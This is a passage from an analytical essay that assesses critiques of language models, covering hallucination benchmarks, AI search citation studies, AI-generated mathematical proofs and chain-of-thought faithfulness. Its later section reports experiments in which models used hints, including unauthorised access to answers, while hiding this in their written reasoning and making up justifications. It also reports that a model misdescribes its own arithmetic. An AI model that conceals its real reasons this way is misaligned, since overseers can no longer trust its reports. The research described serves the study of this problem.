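*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that independently compares AI models, penalises wrong guesses. Its 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics measure what models can recall rather than look up. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and abstaining scores zero. This is a threshold of 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' terms, so a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

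In November 2025, all but three of the models were wrong more often than they were right, and the best net score, on a scale from −100 to 100, was slightly above zero. By spring 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a top score of 33, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the autumn 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54. That rise probably understates the progress, since the new version drops questions that had become too easy.

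The company also publishes an easily misread "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. A model that declined every question would therefore have a perfect rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, which means that it got fewer than half the questions right.

Accuracy and restraint can come apart. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on the autumn list, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score. The published scores imply roughly the following results, as percentages of all questions:

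| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Declined or only partly right | 10 | 37 |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 68 | 59 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | 46 | 54 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | 2 | 45 |

Claude wins under right-or-wrong grading, but Gemini overtakes it once the penalty for an error exceeds about half a point. The last row is a little unfair to Claude, which might have declined to answer more often if told that errors would be penalized so heavily.

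When Claude Fable 5.1 didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about seven times in ten, while Gemini 4 Carbon mostly declined or gave a partial answer. "By design, it guesses" describes Claude fairly well but Gemini poorly. Such a large difference between two leading products suggests that guessing depends heavily on how a company trains its model. However, the questions were hard and the models answered them from memory, so the error rates don't carry over to everyday use. The net score also doesn't measure whether the wrong answers sounded confident.

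The incentives have started to change. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on the company's general ranking partly to "lower hallucinations". In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new version of the ranking in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination for 5%. This partly meets Kalai and colleagues' call for penalties for error in the mainstream rankings rather than in specialist tests that developers could ignore, though accuracy still has twice the weight of avoiding hallucination.

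### What web search adds

Bergstrom and West's original lesson on search didn't cover retrieval. According to the *Changelog*, they added a paragraph in March 2025 acknowledging that newer models can search the web and give sources. They argue that this process suffers from "the same fabrications and confident false assertions" as language models in general, and they cite a study in which commercial models cited incorrect or non-existent sources between 37% and 94% of the time.

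*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published in CJR, tested eight AI search tools. The researchers took an excerpt from each of ten articles from each of twenty publishers, and asked the tools to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results. The tools were wrong on more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. Perplexity was wrong on 37% of its queries and Grok 3 on 94%.

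These figures are failure rates on the task of finding a quotation's source. A reader of the course would probably take them as the share of bad citations in answers to ordinary questions, which they don't measure. The Tow Center says that its design may not reflect typical use, that it ran each query only once and that its findings don't extend to all models. Some of the publishers had also blocked the tools' crawlers.

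The study is better evidence for the claim about confident guessing, because the tools could have declined to answer when they couldn't find an article. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 responses and never declined. Paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more queries right than the free ones but also more wrong, because they declined less often. Microsoft's Copilot, by contrast, declined more questions than it answered. The frequent guessing is what one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument, because under right-or-wrong grading a guess can still earn credit when a search finds nothing.

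European broadcasters have since tested AI assistants in conditions closer to everyday use. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, with faulty sourcing in 31% of all answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a summary by the German broadcaster that took part, describes the 45% as answers that misrepresented the news, although that figure also counts faulty sourcing.

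Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing trouble. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem, against less than 25% for each of the other products. It also reports that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the BBC's earlier round of testing to 37% within the year. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still citing the October 2025 results in July 2026. Those results describe models that are now more than a year old.

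A newer test had a more favourable result. The American radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged in 12 of 180 answers. On 18 of 120 result pages from four search engines, the relevant links offered only the false version. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links.

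The same article mentions a study from Washington University in St. Louis, which found that the cited pages didn't support about 11% of the factual claims in Google's AI summaries. The study measures something much closer to what the course's sentence appears to be about, and its figure is much lower than 37%, although it covers a different product and counts claims rather than sources. Bergstrom and West could improve the course by adding it.

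Even answers that match their sources perfectly can be wrong, because the sources can be bad. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found chatbots repeating material from those outlets. By Fisher's undemanding standard, a chatbot that repeats a bad source isn't bullshitting, but the reader is no better off. Links help only readers who follow them, and Reeves's *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they do.

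### What the critics can still say

Bergstrom and West added their account of RLHF to the first lesson in April 2026. They concede that a system that merely predicted text couldn't hold a conversation so well, then explain that feedback teaches models what people want to hear. Their account leaves out training that grades models against known answers. A machine that had learned only to please would rarely contradict anyone, yet when NPR asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise. Such results show that training teaches models more than how to please people, though pleasing people can still take priority, as it plainly did in the shop experiment.

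In one of the course's *Video transcripts*, a high-school student describes a history teacher who presents slides made by ChatGPT and discovers their mistakes while reading them aloud. West replies that language models now produce a "baseline bullshit" and adds, "I don't see that changing anytime soon." He worries that the teacher saves a little time while everyone else spends more time checking.

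If Bergstrom means that the error rate won't reach zero, he has been right so far, though the computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit objects that people and encyclopedias also err. If he means that it won't fall much, test results contradict him. In November 2025 the best model on AA-Omniscience was right only slightly more often than it was wrong, and Gemini 4 Carbon now gives about thirteen right answers for each wrong one. But how much checking people must do also depends on whether they can tell which answers are doubtful. A student who can't tell which date on a teacher's slides is false has to check them all, even if only one is wrong.

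Hicks, Humphries and Slater hold that even a true statement can be bullshit, so on their view a low error rate can't show that a model is concerned with truth. Abstention is more informative, because a system whose answers were unrelated to their likely truth would not withhold doubtful answers more often than others. Kalai and colleagues suggest a way to check this. Researchers could give a model the same questions with stated confidence thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and see whether it answers fewer of them as the threshold rises and gets a larger share of those right. They leave open whether existing models would pass.

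Passing the test would be strong evidence against the Undark version of the charge, even if the makers took care only because they wanted to sell a better product. It wouldn't persuade the Glasgow philosophers.

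## Whether models reason, and whether their accounts of it can be believed

In July 2025 Jeffrey Shallit published a critique of Bergstrom and West's course. He argued that claims they make about all language models are false for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. He also complained that they say models don't "understand" anything but give no test of understanding.

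The second complaint is easy to confirm. In a video transcript on the course's website, The Bullshit Machines, Bergstrom tells a student that a chatbot "doesn't understand anything" and "doesn't think". He avoids such words for a practical reason. He keeps forgetting that he is talking to a machine, and then expects it to know or do things it can't. Avoiding the words may be good advice, but his reason doesn't provide a way to test whether chatbots understand or think.

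The course explains why Bergstrom and West distrust the tests that other people use. Its sixth lesson, *No, They Aren't Doing That*, describes the kind of question that researchers ask children to study moral reasoning. Nancy leaves a shop with a candy bar that she didn't want to pay for, while William forgets the pencil in his pocket. Did one of them do something worse? A model may answer well because its training text contains the same question, or because it can infer what people usually say. Its answer doesn't show that it reasons about morality as people do.

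These objections largely don't apply to mathematical proofs. If nobody has proved a statement, the training text contains no proof of it to copy. And whether an argument is valid depends on its steps, however its writer arrived at them.

### How a chain of thought improves answers

Reasoning models are trained on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or code that has to pass tests, and the training rewards only correct answers. The model writes out many attempts, and the training algorithm makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to reason, because attempts that include steps such as splitting a problem into parts or double-checking a result succeed more often, so those steps become more common.

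Writing helps because a model does a limited amount of computation for each word, but can read everything it has written so far. To multiply 47 by 36 in one go, it would have to produce 1,692 without any working. If it first writes that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, it only has to add two numbers. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends thinking of the chain of thought as a scratchpad more than as a story about the model's reasoning.

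The reward depends only on the final answer, not on whether the steps describe what happened inside the model. A chain of thought can therefore be useful without being an accurate report. Many companies also show users only a summary of it, which could be wrong even if the original was accurate.

### Two proofs from November 2026

The best evidence on whether models reason comes from problems that people had failed to solve. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about whether quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about random data. They showed that quantum computers can't have this advantage if a certain statement about polynomials is true.

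PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) illustrates the statement with a polynomial in four bits, each of which is 0 or 1:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the change in f when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all 16 inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2 when x₂ is 1 and does nothing when x₂ is 0, so its influence is 0.02. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that every polynomial of this kind, with values between 0 and 1, has at least one fairly influential bit, however many bits there are. Its influence is at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of f and d is its degree (here 2, because no term multiplies more than two bits). If they are right, an ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential bit until the rest hardly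 matter, and so predict what a quantum computer would answer for most inputs.

PSI, or Physical Superintelligence, is a start-up whose research system ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. The system completed a proof on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, accepted it.

The model can't have copied this proof from its training text, because nobody had one. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls an attempted proof he blogged about in 2019, which turned out to be wrong, and mentions researchers who had built research programmes around the problem. The new proof does draw on earlier work, including ideas from Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. Four mathematicians who had proved a special case in August have since read it and written an exposition for experts.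 They told PSI that everything comes together "in a rather magical way."

Two weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is roughly that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as if chance had placed them. The proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The title makes fun of "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models from 2021. Aaronson warns that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit bugs in Lean to prove something false, but he sees no sign of that here. So far, mathematicians have had to retract several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate, but none that had one.

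Those retractions bear on whether models can reason. Language models can produce long, valid and original arguments, so the premise that they lack the capacity for logic can't be right. They also produce arguments that look like proofs but aren't.

### Whether a valid proof can be bullshit

Bergstrom and West's definition of bullshit covers disregard for "logical consistency" as well as for truth. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls that David Hilbert, about a century ago, defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". It is hard to imagine a stricter standard of logical consistency, and Lean enforces one of this sort line by line. If the makers' intentions determine whether something is bullshit, as the Undark essay proposed, PSI's decision to check the proof with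 Lean is enough to refute the charge.

A long proof allows so many possible next steps that a program guessing at random would never finish, so the model must have proposed valid and useful steps far more often than chance would. This counts against the reply that the model is still bullshitting and Lean merely throws the bad steps away. On Fisher's definition, the system as a whole isn't bullshitting either, because it includes a check that could have stopped a false answer. The proof passes Wyatt's test too, since it furthers at least one aim of the inquiry, finding out whether the conjecture is true.

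A valid proof can still have some of the features of bullshit. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, including a Lean-certified proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She thought the paper read like something by a person on psychedelics, and complained of "name dropping of previous work" without enough explanation. Human bullshit also uses references that impress more than they explain, and Lean won't remove them because it checks only the logic.

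Critics of the Riemann proof have mostly objected to things other than its logic. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) complains that AI companies value technical validity over understanding and accountability, and that nobody can claim to understand this proof or take responsibility for it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, add that a traditional proof gives mathematicians a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because they can in principle check the proof themselves. A proof has to be intelligible and shareable for them to do that.

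These are serious objections to 17.4 million lines of code as a contribution to mathematics, but they do little to defend the premise about reasoning, since an argument can be logical even if people can't understand it. Experts have read and understood the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, so it also meets the critics' own standard. That makes it the better test case, even though the Riemann hypothesis is far more famous.

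Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that it generalises. Alpöge guided the models for months, and they relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people built over years. Marcus compares the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

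His point about guidance has less force against PSI's three-day run, although Aaronson says he doesn't know how much of the work was done by the model and how much by the surrounding system. His point about checking is harder to answer, because software such as Lean can readily check a proof, but nobody has an equivalent for a business plan or a medical opinion. The retractions of unchecked results suggest that checking matters even within mathematics.

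Other doubters have shifted from reasoning to creativity. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) reports a colleague's claim that AI can't be creative because it has never come up with a *question* as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. Bergstrom and West's claim was about logic, and a machine can follow an argument about a problem it didn't choose.

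### What Bergstrom and West took back

When Bergstrom and West launched the course in February 2025, they described their viewpoint as "cautious, but not deflationary". At the time, the first lesson stated that language models "don't engage in logical reasoning". Readers pointed out that models with a chain of thought arguably do. On 13 February, according to the *Changelog*, Bergstrom and West replaced this with the claim that models "don't reason the way that people do". They still thought the original was true of basic models. They explained that they could have looked for a definition of reasoning that excluded the newer ones, but were not eager to fight over the point.

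Bergstrom and West didn't apply the change consistently. The first lesson still ends with a warning not to think that models "are capable of logical reasoning", and the second still says that models have no rules of logic. *Turing Tests and Bullshit Benchmarks*, the third lesson, still denies models "the capacity to think through problems logically". Shallit's complaint in July was therefore fair, although Bergstrom and West had accepted much of it five months earlier.

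In April 2025 Bergstrom and West spent much of an afternoon asking o3 where photographs had been taken, and found it "uncannily good". Given a photograph of a city street at twilight, with the location data removed from the file, o3 named a neighbourhood of Seattle and listed its clues, including a Washington licence plate, part of a street sign and the slope of the road. Bergstrom and West called the results "pretty amazing", but presented them as an example of information retrieval. That label seems too narrow, because people would ordinarily call working out a location from such clues inference. The list doesn't prove that o3 used those clues, though.

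They turned to that problem in July, when they described chain-of-thought summaries as classic bullshit. Their *Changelog* entry refers to "Anthropic's own admission" that such summaries don't accurately represent what the machine was doing. It doesn't name a study, but the most likely one is a study Anthropic published in April.

### Whether the written reasoning is honest

Researchers at Anthropic gave multiple-choice questions to two reasoning models, the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They added a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or fake metadata that contained the answer. After checking that the models had used the hints, they counted how often the chain of thought mentioned them. Claude's did so 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For a more troubling group of hints, including a statement that the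 model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

In another experiment the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. In one question, the model had to choose whether red meat, dietary fat, fish or obesity increases the risk of cancer. The hint pointed to fish, and the model wrote a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint. This fits Bergstrom and West's definition of bullshit very well, because the argument served to make the answer look justified and had nothing to do with why the model chose it.

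The questions may have been too easy to show how models behave when they need to write out their reasoning. Anthropic's researchers suggest that on harder tasks a model might not be able to avoid writing down its true reasoning. They tried training Claude to rely more on its chain of thought for difficult mathematics and coding problems. Faithfulness at first rose by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, but it levelled off at absolute scores of only 28% and 20%.

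Researchers who repeated the hint test on thirty models in 2026 found that all thirty followed hints at least sometimes. The models were more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers couldn't reproduce the published numbers for R1, partly, it seems, because the scores depend heavily on which AI model judges the text, so the original percentages are best treated as rough.

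For the newest models, the researchers could read only summaries of the chain of thought. If a summary leaves out a hint, an outsider can't tell whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Anthropic's original study examined the chain of thought itself, so it can't show that summaries are inaccurate. Bergstrom and West treat summaries and the chain of thought as the same thing. Their description of text "intended to impress or persuade" fits a summary that a company writes for its customers better than a scratchpad that training has shaped to produce correct answers.

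None of this makes the new proofs less valid, because readers can still check the argument. Mathematicians, too, rarely publish the dead ends and lucky guesses that led to a theorem. An unfaithful chain of thought does more damage when readers can't check the argument and rely on the model's account of why it reached its answer.

### Asking a model why it did something

In the sixth lesson, Bergstrom and West make the broader claim that language models are "not capable" of examining their own behaviour and explaining it. They admit that they have asked a model why it had just done something. They compare its answers to those of Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and has to guess at his own past.

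Anthropic's research on the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku includes an example that supports them. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is the method taught in school but not the one it had used.

The lesson ends by inviting students to think of a way to test whether a model can accurately report why it did what it did. The hint experiment is such a test, at least for reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. In a sizeable minority of cases, the models acknowledged a hint that had influenced their answer, which is hard to reconcile with the unqualified claim that they are "not capable" of this.

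But the hint was in the prompt, and a model might mention a professor's opinion simply because it was there. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how often models credit a hint that didn't affect their answer. If models did so just as often as when the hint did affect it, the admissions would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

Another lesson, whose introduction Bergstrom and West rewrote in August 2026, still says that a language model can't express its own thoughts, because it isn't "the sort of agent that is capable of having thoughts". The experiments don't depend on whether models have thoughts, because they compare a model's explanation with what changed its answer. A user can run a similar test by removing a suspicious detail from a question and asking it again in a fresh conversation, several times if the answers vary. The results are better evidence of whether the detail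 mattered than the model's own explanation.
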